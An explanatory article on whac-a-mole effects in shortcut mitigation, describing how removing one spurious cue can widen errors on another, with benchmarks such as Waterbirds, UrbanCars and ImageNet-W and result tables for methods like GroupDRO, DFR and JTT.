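# Whac-a-mole effects in shortcut mitigation: when removing one shortcut amplifies another

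## Shortcuts and the methods used to remove them

A whac-a-mole effect occurs in machine learning when making a model less dependent on one misleading cue raises its errors on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named it after the arcade game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up. Researchers have looked for it in image classifiers, language models and the reward models that score a language model's answers during training.

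A shortcut is a misleading cue that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions where people will use the model. The core feature is the cue that the designers meant the model to use. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) recounts a case in which networks meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed from hospital to hospital.

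The same problem is also called spurious correlation, Clever Hans behaviour or confounding, among other names. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. It defines a spurious correlation as a link in the data between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task, and says a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on that link. Experimental papers use the terms more loosely, and often use "the background shortcut" to mean the cue itself.

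### Waterbirds, groups and standard training

The most widely used example is Waterbirds, an image dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a new scene. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the bird as the core feature and the background as the shortcut. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest, while the remaining 5% of each have the other kind of background. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the background does not help predict the label.

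Whether the background is a shortcut depends on the task. According to the 2024 survey, if the task were to identify the habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the spurious one.

A group is the set of examples that share the same label and shortcut value. Waterbirds has four groups. An image's background is aligned if it suggests the correct label and flipped if it suggests the wrong one.

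| Group | Training images | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | aligned |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | aligned |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | flipped |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | flipped |

The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Its table swaps the two bird classes, so the rows above follow the description by Sagawa and colleagues, in which waterbirds on land are the smallest group.

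Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the model's average loss on the training set, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for example i, yᵢ is the correct label, and the loss ℓ measures how far apart they are. The loss depends only on the predictions and labels, not on whether the model used the bird or the background. A rule based only on the background would misclassify 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%), but these would include every image in two of the four groups. For this reason researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group.

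Sagawa and colleagues used standard training on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50, a common image network, that had already learned from the large photograph collection ImageNet. The trained network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, was 97.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. So the network had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that covered new ones. Idrissi and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a small artificial problem, where they could see how it arose. The model used the shortcut to classify the large groups and used random noise in the inputs to memorise the members of the small ones.

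Worst-group accuracy under standard training varies widely between studies, even for the same kind of network on the same dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%. Idrissi and colleagues reach 85.5% by choosing the settings and stopping point that did best on the worst group of a validation set, the held-out data used to tune a model. Sagawa and colleagues got 6.7% when they stopped training after one pass through the data. A claim that a method reduced or increased errors on flipped examples therefore means little unless the same study also ran standard training under comparable conditions.

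### Four families of mitigation

Mitigation means changing the data, the training or the trained model to reduce reliance on a shortcut. The methods fall into four families, which differ mainly in what the developer must know beforehand.

**Reweighting and resampling** methods use labels that record the shortcut's value for every training image. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. During training it gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each update accordingly. This does little for a network that fits its training data perfectly, since every group then has a loss near zero. With a strong penalty on large network weights, which prevents a perfect fit, GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds, against 21.3% for standard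 training under the same penalty. Idrissi and colleagues studied a simpler method, SUBG, which discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of 4,795 images, in which the background no longer predicts the bird. SUBG still scored 89.1%, slightly above the 87.1% they obtained with GroupDRO.

Domain-independent training uses the same labels to train a separate classifier for each value of the shortcut, all on top of one shared set of features. Each training image updates only the classifier for its own shortcut value, so the shortcut is constant across the images that train any one classifier. At test time, the model adds the scores of all the classifiers together. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) tested the method on ten kinds of object, five shown mostly in colour and five mostly in greyscale,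 and it raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.0%.

**Retraining only the last layer.** Deep feature reweighting (DFR) replaces the final layer of a network that has gone through standard training. This layer turns the network's internal features into a decision, and the developer fits the new one on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common. Only this set needs shortcut labels. The method is based on a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that a network trained on Waterbirds scored 73.8% on its worst group with the backgrounds in place, but 93.7% when they replaced every background with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave the background too much weight. DFR raised worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test images to 92.9%. It is more limited when the shortcut is much simpler than the core feature and always predicts the training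 label, because the network's features then contain less information about the core feature. In an artificial dataset of that kind, where each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the core feature from the network with high accuracy.

Some methods don't need shortcut labels on the training images. They infer the labels from an early or biased model, relying on an assumption about what that model has learned. *Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced JTT, which trains a first model in the standard way and uses it to identify examples that get extra weight when training a second. Idrissi and colleagues describe the first model as trained only briefly, with the extra weight going to the images it gets wrong. JTT assumes that a barely trained model sorts images by the shortcut, so its mistakes are mostly images where the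 shortcut is flipped. Learning from Failure (LfF) also assumes that the model picks up the shortcut early, and uses this to infer graded labels. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) also uses an under-trained model as its reference, while DebiAN trains the reference model and the corrected model side by side.

Methods in this family are only partly free of labels, because developers normally still use a labelled validation set to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by 10 to 24 points across seven methods, and by about 20 for JTT. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) points out that labels are also hard to avoid in principle, because two different causal processes can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable. In that case, no procedure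 can identify the shortcut from the data alone, and a method that seems to do so relies on a guess about what shortcuts look like.

**Editing the cue in training images.** The fourth family, targeted augmentation, alters the shortcut directly. A developer can swap backgrounds between classes, overlay a watermark on randomly chosen images, or redraw photographs in the style of paintings to disrupt their texture. The model then trains on the same object with different versions of the cue. The developer does not need a label for each image, but must know what type of shortcut is present and have a tool that changes it while leaving the core feature intact. In some recent systems, generative models propose the edits and a second model checks them, because an edit that changes the bird but keeps the old label trains the model against the core feature. Developers also use general-purpose augmentations,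 which are designed to raise ordinary accuracy and require no knowledge of any shortcut. Li and colleagues count these as a separate category.

All four families help when there is a single known shortcut. Alavi ran a method from each on Waterbirds, using the same network type and optimiser. Worst-group accuracy was 74.1% with standard training, 80.6% with JTT, 86.3% with GroupDRO, 92.2% with DFR and 94.0% with exact background swaps.

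### The whac-a-mole claim and its two readings

Each of these methods acts on some shortcuts (the covered ones) and leaves the rest (the uncovered ones) alone. GroupDRO with background labels covers the background but not a watermark in the same pictures, because the labels don't record it. Li and colleagues claim that "mitigating one shortcut amplifies reliance on others", where the others are the uncovered shortcuts.

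Earlier work largely missed whac-a-mole effects because most researchers designed and tested their methods on the assumption that the training data contained one shortcut. The Waterbirds benchmark, for example, measures only reliance on the background. Ordinary photographs often contain more than one shortcut. In ImageNet's volleyball class, both the background and a co-occurring object can serve as shortcuts. A benchmark that tracks only one shortcut cannot detect errors that arise when a model shifts to another.

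Some datasets do label several attributes. CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must sort into toxic and non-toxic, records mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or black. But when Idrissi and colleagues trained GroupDRO on it, they followed earlier practice and merged all eight into one yes-or-no attribute. Li and colleagues objected that some other datasets with several attributes used unrealistic cues built from handwritten digits, and that for others nobody had checked whether models learned the extra attributes as shortcuts. They built their own test set, UrbanCars, with two known shortcuts in every picture.

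When there are two shortcuts, worst-group accuracy is not enough to evaluate a method. The worst group is usually the one where both shortcuts are flipped, and accuracy there can improve while the model gets worse on images where only one is flipped. Li and colleagues therefore compute a gap for each shortcut, which is the drop from ordinary test accuracy to accuracy on images where only that shortcut is flipped. In their slides for the CVPR computer vision conference, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) define a method as amplifying a shortcut if it enlarges that shortcut's gap relative to standard training.

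That definition is narrower than the phrase "amplifies reliance" suggests. The phrase could mean that the model now gives the other shortcut more weight in its decisions, or that it makes more errors on examples where the other shortcut is flipped. More weight tends to produce more errors, but errors can also rise while the weight stays the same.

Suppose a bird classifier adds up evidence, giving 3 points to the bird, 4 to the background and 2 to a watermark that is common on pictures of one class. If an image's background suggests the wrong class but its watermark suggests the right one, the right class wins by 5 points to 4. If a developer then removes the watermark's influence, the right class loses by 3 points to 4. This widens the accuracy gap between images with typical and misleading backgrounds, even though the background still counts for 4 points.

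Alavi derives the same behaviour in a simplified model based on logistic regression. Covering one shortcut sets its weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, but errors can still rise in groups where the covered shortcut had favoured the correct label. He calls this a loss of "accidental support". Whether a given group is then misclassified depends on the strength of the remaining evidence for and against the correct label.

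If removing one shortcut makes the model rely more on another, each correction leaves the developer with a stronger shortcut to deal with. If the removed shortcut had only been cancelling out some of the other's errors, the remaining shortcut is no stronger than it was at the start. Most studies of the effect measure errors, as Li and colleagues do with their gaps, and either process could widen these gaps. One way to distinguish the two is to change one cue in an image, hold everything else fixed, and measure how much the model's score changes.

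## Test sets with several shortcuts

Testing whether mitigating one shortcut amplifies another requires images in which one cue points to the wrong label and the other points to the right one. Waterbirds has no such images because it varies only the background. Some researchers have therefore assembled images from parts, which lets them set every cue. Others use real photographs and either rely on attributes that people have already labelled or alter one cue.

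### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues made each UrbanCars image by pasting a car in the centre of a scene and another object to its right. The task is to classify the car as urban (such as a sedan or hatchback) or country (such as a pickup truck or van). The shortcuts are the background and the co-occurring object. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest roads and field roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and the country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

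The training set has 8,000 images, 4,000 for each type of car. The background and the object each agree with the car type in 95% of images. Li and colleagues set the two cues independently within each class, so both agree with the car type in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images, and neither does in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

| Background | Co-occurring object | Share of training set | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
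| aligned | aligned | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| flipped | aligned | 4.75% | 380 |
| aligned | flipped | 4.75% | 380 |
| flipped | flipped | 0.25% | 20 |

Each row covers both types of car, so UrbanCars has eight groups. The two smallest contain ten training images each, but all eight are equally common in the validation and test sets.

Li and colleagues start from ordinary accuracy, which weights each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. Write A with two letters for the accuracy on one row of the table, the first letter for the background and the second for the object, with a for aligned and f for flipped. Then:

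- ordinary accuracy = 0.9025 A(aa) + 0.0475 A(fa) + 0.0475 A(af) + 0.0025 A(ff)
- background gap = ordinary accuracy − A(fa)
- co-occurring-object gap = ordinary accuracy − A(af)
- combined gap = ordinary accuracy − A(ff)

The paper prints these drops with a minus sign. Standard training reached 97.6% ordinary accuracy, with a background gap of 15.3 points, an object gap of 11.2 and a combined gap of 69.2. Accuracy with both cues flipped was therefore 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

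Li and colleagues do not rely on worst-group accuracy because it covers only images with both cues flipped. It can therefore improve while the gap for one cue widens. In one of their runs, GroupDRO with labels for the background alone raised worst-group accuracy from 29.3% to 39.5% but widened the object gap from 11.3 to 26.9 points.

The combined gap under standard training is much larger than the sum of the other two gaps. When only the background is flipped, the object still indicates the right answer, so the model correctly classifies many images it would otherwise get wrong. Because the background gap is measured on images where the object still indicates the right answer, it can widen simply because the model stops using the object, even if the model gives the background no more weight. To check whether a model does give the background more weight, a researcher can replace one cue at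 a time, using the outlines of each car and object that come with UrbanCars.

### ImageNet-W and the tests used beside it

ImageNet-W measures reliance on a shortcut that is in ImageNet by accident. ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, one of which is "carton". Many carton images in the training set have a watermark across the middle in Chinese characters, naming a carton factory or someone to contact there, but none in the validation set do. A ResNet-50 scored 48% on cartons, compared with 76% over all classes.

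To build the test, Li and colleagues laid a translucent watermark over every image in the ImageNet validation set. The text repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. They compute two scores:

- The ImageNet-W gap is the drop in accuracy over all 1,000 classes when the watermark is added.
- The Carton gap is the rise in accuracy on the carton class. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a single image changes this score by 2 points.

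A watermark also covers part of the picture, so it could lower accuracy even if the model didn't associate it with cartons. Li and colleagues therefore measured how the watermark changed the predicted probability of "carton". For a standard ResNet-50, the average probability over all validation images rose from 0.07% to more than 7%. Accuracy fell by 26.7 points, which suggests that mistaken carton predictions account for only part of the drop.

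The size of the drop also depends on the text. The same network lost about 12 points with a Korean watermark, about 6 with a string of simpler Chinese characters, and about 3 with a Japanese watermark. Li and colleagues chose the wording that caused the largest drop and looked most like the watermarks in the training images. The ImageNet-W gap is useful for comparing models under one watermark, but a poor estimate of how much watermarks lower accuracy in general.

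Li and colleagues use three existing test sets to measure two other ImageNet shortcuts:

- **Background.** ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes and shows objects pasted onto new backgrounds. The gap is the drop in accuracy when the background comes from a random class instead of from another image of the same class.
- **Texture.** Stylized ImageNet redraws photographs in the style of paintings, which keeps most of the shapes but replaces the textures. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. For each, the gap is the drop from accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes.

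Together with ImageNet-W, these tests can show that a method improved a model on one cue and made it worse on another. But each test changes its own cue in its own set of images. No image has both a flipped background and a misleading watermark, so the tests have no equivalent of the combined gap. The sizes of the gaps also cannot be compared across tests. A standard ResNet-50 lost 69 points on Stylized ImageNet and 5 on ImageNet-9, but redrawing a photograph as a painting changes its colours and fine detail as well as its texture. The meaningful comparison is between a method and standard training on the same test.

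### Other image test sets

Other test sets differ widely in how many shortcuts they measure and how tightly they control them.

| Test set | Task | Shortcuts measured | Agreement with the label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | ten handwritten digits | seven planted: digit colour, digit position, background colour, texture type, texture colour, surrounding shapes, colour of those shapes | 70% for each |
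| CelebA with several attributes | blond or non-blond hair | three natural: gender, age and beard | as found in the photographs |
| MultiCelebA | high or low cheekbones | natural: gender and age, plus an open mouth in one version | 95.3% for gender and for age |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | four dog breeds | one planted: background | 100%, between pairs of breeds and pairs of backgrounds |
| MetaCoCo | 100 classes of object | 155 natural contexts, such as snow or autumn | not fixed |

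In **Biased MNIST**, from Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan's *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021), each digit sits in one cell of a three-by-three grid, surrounded by distracting shapes. Every cue has ten possible values, one matched to each digit, and a training image shows the matched value with probability 0.7. In the test set that probability is 0.1, so the cues carry no information about the digit.

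For each cue, Shrestha and colleagues compute the accuracy on images with the matched value minus the accuracy on all others. This resembles an UrbanCars gap, but the other shortcut is aligned when an UrbanCars gap is measured, whereas each of the other six cues in the Biased MNIST test set is aligned only a tenth of the time. The model therefore has little support from the other cues to lose, so a larger difference is harder to explain by that loss.

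A model may also not use a cue that was planted in the dataset. Digit position made a difference of only 2.2 to 8.7 points across methods. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that their network could not use position, so they added layers that feed it the coordinates of each pixel. The difference then rose to 11.1 to 25.6 points.

The name "Biased-MNIST" refers to different datasets in different papers. *Partition-and-Debias* (2023) lists a different set of seven shortcuts, including digit scale and accompanying letters, and *FLAC* (2023) uses a version whose only shortcut is colour.

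CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, each labelled for 40 attributes. Most studies use it to predict hair colour with gender as the only shortcut, because blond men make up 0.86% of the training images. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) treated gender, age and the presence of a beard as possible shortcuts for a hair-colour model. They found that the internal features learned in standard training grouped people with beards together, and did the same for young people, even though the model had never seen those labels. Nearly everyone with a beard is a man, so when attributes are scored one at a time, a poor score for beards may partly reflect reliance on gender.

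Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) drew **MultiCelebA** from CelebA in *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*. This subset has almost the same structure as UrbanCars. Gender and age are both aligned in 90.82% of training images, only gender is flipped in 4.48%, only age is flipped in another 4.48%, and both are flipped in 0.22%. Kim and colleagues report accuracy for each combination and the unweighted average of the four.

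Gender and age predict the label equally well in this training set, but the model relied more on gender. Accuracy under standard training was 89.2% when only age was flipped, 58.2% when only gender was flipped, and 19.0% when both were. A version with three shortcuts adds whether the mouth is slightly open. The methods receive no labels for this attribute, so it serves as an uncovered shortcut. With all three flipped, accuracy under standard training was 11.1%.

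***Spawrious*** (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to make 152,064 pictures of dogs in six kinds of place. In the many-to-many versions, the shortcut links pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In the easy version, for example, the training images show bulldogs and dachshunds only on dirt or in jungle, and labradors and corgis only in snow or on beaches. In these images, the background narrows the answer to two breeds but does not help to tell those two apart. The test images swap the two pairs of backgrounds.

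Every test image in Spawrious has a flipped background, so plain test accuracy measures performance on flipped examples. Lynch and colleagues used that score, and *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) added worst-group accuracy. Neither score can reveal a whac-a-mole effect between different cues, because the background is the only shortcut that Spawrious measures.

*MetaCoCo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 175,637 real photographs, each labelled with a class and a context, such as a dog in snow or on rock. It tests few-shot classification, in which a model trains on some classes and must then recognise new ones from a handful of examples. To estimate how strongly contexts interfere, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The average score between an image and its class name was 0.142, lower than in any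 of the 17 other datasets they examined, where it ranged from 0.164 to 0.266. They attribute the low score to context, but small or partly hidden objects would lower it too, and the score does not show that a trained classifier relies on context.

MetaCoCo can show that accuracy falls when contexts change, but it is less suited to separating two shortcuts in the same picture. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a subset of MetaCoCo's animal pictures and used it alongside UrbanCars to test whether models detect objects from classes they were not trained on.

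### Planted, correlated and unlisted shortcuts

Planting a shortcut lets researchers control its strength and ensure that it is irrelevant to the task, such as a cow placed beside a van when the task is to identify the type of vehicle. Natural shortcuts are harder to interpret because they may be relevant. In MultiCelebA, for example, an open mouth may carry some real information about how the cheekbones look, since it may be part of a smile, which lifts the cheeks. However, a model may treat planted cues such as pasted objects and coloured digits differently from anything in ordinary photographs.

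Natural shortcuts also differ in where they come from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing near water, from those introduced during data collection, such as a photographer's signature appearing on only one class. More careful collection can remove the signature, but a representative sample of bird photographs will still show most waterbirds near water.

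UrbanCars and MultiCelebA keep their two main shortcuts independent within each class, which real data seldom do. If a developer resamples UrbanCars until the background no longer predicts the car type, the object therefore still matches the car type 95% of the time. Now suppose that half of the images with a mismatched background also had a mismatched object. Both cues would match the car type in 92.5% of images, only the background in 2.5%, only the object in 2.5%, and neither in 2.5%, so each cue would still match 95% of the time. Balancing the background would then reduce the object's match rate to about 74%, even though the developer had no labels for the object. Independent shortcuts rule out this reduction, so these test sets may overstate how strong an uncorrected shortcut remains when cues tend to occur together.

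All these scores can measure only shortcuts that someone has already identified, which can take years. Researchers had used ImageNet for more than a decade before Li and colleagues reported the carton watermark. Shrestha and colleagues imitate an unknown shortcut by withholding its labels from the method and using them only for scoring, as Kim and colleagues do with the open mouth.

A partial solution is to group test examples by how common their answers are, which doesn't require naming a cue. Shrestha and colleagues did this with GQA-OOD, a set of questions about images whose test examples are split into those with frequent answers and those with rare ones. Lower accuracy on the rare answers shows that a model relies on regularities in the training data, but not which ones.

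### How rankings depend on the score

Shrestha and colleagues express the choice of score as a single number, α. If group g makes up a share p(g) of the training data and the model's accuracy on it is A(g), then

Acc(α) = Σ p(g)^α A(g) / Σ p(g)^α.

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary accuracy, setting it to 0 weights every group equally, and negative values give rare groups more weight than common ones. For the standard model on UrbanCars, the formula gives 97.6% at α = 1, about 74% at α = 0 and about 34% at α = −1.

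The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. Kim and colleagues compared eight methods on UrbanCars, including standard training and their own. SUBG had the second-smallest combined gap, at 6.3 points, but came sixth in accuracy on images with both cues flipped (64.8%) and last in ordinary accuracy (71.1%). SUBG cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which here leaves only 80 of the 8,000 training images. Its gap was small largely because its accuracy was low everywhere. The other seven methods ranked nearly the same on both the gap and the accuracy with both cues flipped, with two pairs of neighbours changing places. Gaps can therefore be compared safely only alongside the ordinary accuracy from which they are calculated.

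Averages can also hide a whac-a-mole effect. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) introduced Multi-Color MNIST, in which the colours to the left and right of a digit are both shortcuts, and reported accuracy separately for all four combinations. In the figures that Kim and colleagues reproduce, LfF raised accuracy from 79.5% to 98.6% on images where only the left colour was flipped, but lowered it from 96.5% to 4.7% where only the right colour was flipped. The average over the four combinations fell from 74.2% to 52.0%. From that average alone, a reader could tell that LfF did harm, but not that it had nearly eliminated one shortcut while making the other far worse.

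Changing the dataset can reorder methods even more than changing the score. Shrestha and colleagues compared eight methods by average group accuracy. LfF came last on CelebA (77.8%) but first on Biased MNIST (56.6%), while GroupDRO came second on CelebA (88.5%) but last on Biased MNIST (27.2%). GroupDRO did worse on Biased MNIST partly because it received labels for only one of the seven shortcuts in each run, whereas on CelebA its labels covered the one shortcut being tested. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, also found, more widely, that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They concluded that some benchmarks do not measure a method's performance meaningfully, and advised developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

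## Experiments with planted shortcuts

A ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.6% ordinary accuracy on UrbanCars, with gaps of 15.3 points for the background, 11.2 for the object and 69.2 for both. Li and colleagues applied existing mitigation methods to the same kind of network and recorded which gaps widened.

Each result averages six runs with different random seeds, but the paper gives no error bars. The test set contains 500 images, so each gap depends on about 125 of them, and a single image can move a gap by 0.8 points. Li and colleagues also repeated standard training with different stopping rules, and the background gap ranged from 14.6 to 15.4 points. They count any widening of a gap as amplification, but a change of a point or less is weak evidence.

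### Labels for one shortcut

GroupDRO, SUBG, domain-independent training and DFR all narrowed both gaps when given labels for both shortcuts. Li and colleagues then withheld one set of labels, since developers rarely know every shortcut in their data. They also used only the labelled shortcut to decide when to stop training, as a developer in that position would have to.

| Labels | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
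|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard training | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Background | GroupDRO | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | Domain-independent | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Background | SUBG | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Background | DFR | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Object | Standard training | 97.6% | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Object | GroupDRO | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
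| Object | Domain-independent | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Object | SUBG | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Object | DFR | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Standard training uses the labels only to choose the stopping point. A negative gap means the model did better on images with that cue flipped than on ordinary test images.

In all eight cases, the gap for the labeled shortcut narrowed and the gap for the unlabeled shortcut widened. SUBG with object labels caused the largest change, widening the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points. GroupDRO with the same labels widened it to 31.4. With background labels, the object gap grew from 11.3 points to between 13.6 (DFR) and 36.4 (SUBG). Each method widened the background gap more than the object gap when that shortcut was unlabeled, which fits with standard training relying more on the background.

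The combined gap narrowed in all eight cases, sometimes by only a few points. With background labels, domain-independent training raised accuracy on images with both cues flipped from 29.3% to 69.5%, but lowered it from 86.5% to 67.7% on images with only the object flipped. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of image appears in use. In the UrbanCars training set, images with only the object flipped are 19 times as common as images with both cues flipped.

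Part of SUBG's large effect may come from how much data it discards. To balance one shortcut, it keeps 800 of the 8,000 training images. Only about 40 of those are exceptions to the other, uncovered shortcut, compared with 400 in the full set. The version of DFR that Li and colleagues used retrains only the last layer on the same kind of balanced subset. It widened the gap for the uncovered shortcut much less than SUBG did, but it also narrowed the gap for the covered shortcut less. Li and colleagues consider last-layer retraining the more conservative choice when some shortcuts may be unlabelled.

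These gaps do not show whether the models gave the uncovered shortcut more weight. Suppose a model adds up evidence from the car, the background and the object, and a mitigation only sets the object's weight to zero. Accuracy on images with a flipped background should then lie between the two values that standard training reached on such images, 82.2% with the object aligned and 28.8% with it flipped.

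Domain-independent training with object labels scored 58.1% when only the background was flipped and 58.4% when both cues were. These scores are nearly equal, which suggests that the model had stopped using the object cue, and both are well inside the range. Losing the object cue could therefore explain the whole increase in the background gap, from 15.4 to 36.1 points, even if the model gave the background no extra weight. The other seven results also fall within their ranges. SUBG with object labels, at 32.9%, is closest to the bottom of its range, so it fits this explanation by the smallest margin.

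A small gap for the covered shortcut can be misleading too. GroupDRO with object labels had an object gap of only 0.5 points, measured on images with an aligned background. On images with a flipped background, also flipping the object lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 40.8%. The model still used the object, but this barely affected accuracy when the background indicated the correct class.

Because Li and colleagues used the same dataset and type of network throughout, they could attribute the changes in the gaps to the methods. Planted data also make it easy to change one cue without altering the rest of the image, which would show more directly whether the network had come to rely more on the uncovered cue. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes swapping the background of an UrbanCars picture for one of the opposite type, or removing the object, without altering the car. The original scene behind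 the object is available, so no image generator is needed to fill in the area the object covered.

### Guessed labels

LfF, JTT, EIIL and DebiAN infer the shortcut labels instead. JTT and EIIL guess them from a briefly trained model. Li and colleagues tested each method with a model trained for one epoch (one pass through the training data) and for two.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
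|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| LfF | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| JTT, guess after 1 epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| EIIL, guess after 1 epoch | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| JTT, guess after 2 epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, guess after 2 epochs | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| DebiAN | 98.0% | 14.9 | 10.5 | 69.0 |

JTT and EIIL narrowed the background gap but widened the object gap when they inferred groups after one epoch of training. With two epochs, the object gap narrowed and the background gap rose above 20 points. The combined gap narrowed for both methods in both settings.

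To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues tracked what the model had learned at each point in standard training. They compared its "urban" or "country" predictions with the car, background and object labels in the validation set, where the three vary independently. A model that used only the background would match the background label every time and each of the other two half the time.

After one epoch, the model's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of images and with the object in 60.6%. At this stage, a model mostly misclassifies training images where the background is flipped, so a method that gives those images extra weight mainly targets the background shortcut. After two epochs, agreement with the background had fallen to 71.2% and agreement with the object had risen to about 71%. The predictions still matched the car type, which the model was supposed to classify, in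 only about 63% of images.

This explains the results at one epoch better than those at two. If the model follows both cues equally, its mistakes should reflect both, and JTT and EIIL should narrow both gaps. Instead, they corrected so much more for the object cue that the background gap grew wider than under standard training. Li and colleagues conclude that the second epoch reveals the object labels better, but the model's near-equal agreement with the two cues doesn't explain why the correction was so uneven.

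*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* gives more direct evidence from Multi-Color MNIST by tracking which colour each method detected during training. LfF found only the left colour, which matched the digit in 99% of training images and was the more noticeable of the two. This fits LfF's results on that dataset, where it nearly eliminated errors from the left colour but made those from the right colour far worse. DebiAN detected both colours early in training. On UrbanCars, however, it left all three gaps within a point of those from standard training, so it avoided amplification there but mitigated little.

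Training JTT's first model for 40 to 60 epochs, as its developers had done on Waterbirds, did not help either. On UrbanCars, all three gaps stayed within 1.3 points of standard training, presumably because a model trained for that long makes few mistakes on its training images, which leaves JTT few examples to upweight. Li and colleagues also extended LfF with a second network, hoping that each would pick up a different shortcut. The gaps were 15.6, 12.7 and 71.2 points, all slightly wider than under standard training.

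In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) argue that networks tend to learn easy cues first, but that standard training does not keep the stages separate. In their example, most cows appear on grass in daylight and most camels in the desert at night. A network first learns to separate the animals by background. If the developer removes the images the network has already learned, it next learns to use the lighting, and it learns the animals themselves only after those images are removed too. In standard training all the images stay in, and those with many shortcuts interfere with learning from those with few. On this account, a guess made at any one moment may reflect a mixture of cues, in proportions the developer doesn't know.

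### Augmentation and regularisation

Li and colleagues also tested five general-purpose techniques and one augmentation aimed at shortcuts:

- **Mixup** blends two training images and their labels.
- **CutMix** pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area.
- **Cutout** blanks out part of an image.
- **AugMix** combines several altered versions of the same image.
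- **Spectral decoupling** penalises large network outputs, to stop a few dominant features from crowding out the rest.
- **CF+F**, short for counterfactual and factual augmentation, is the targeted method. One altered image has a grey box in place of the car, and another keeps the car but has random noise everywhere else.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
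|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CF+F | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| Mixup | 98.3% | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 |
| AugMix | 98.2% | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 |
| Cutout | 97.8% | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |

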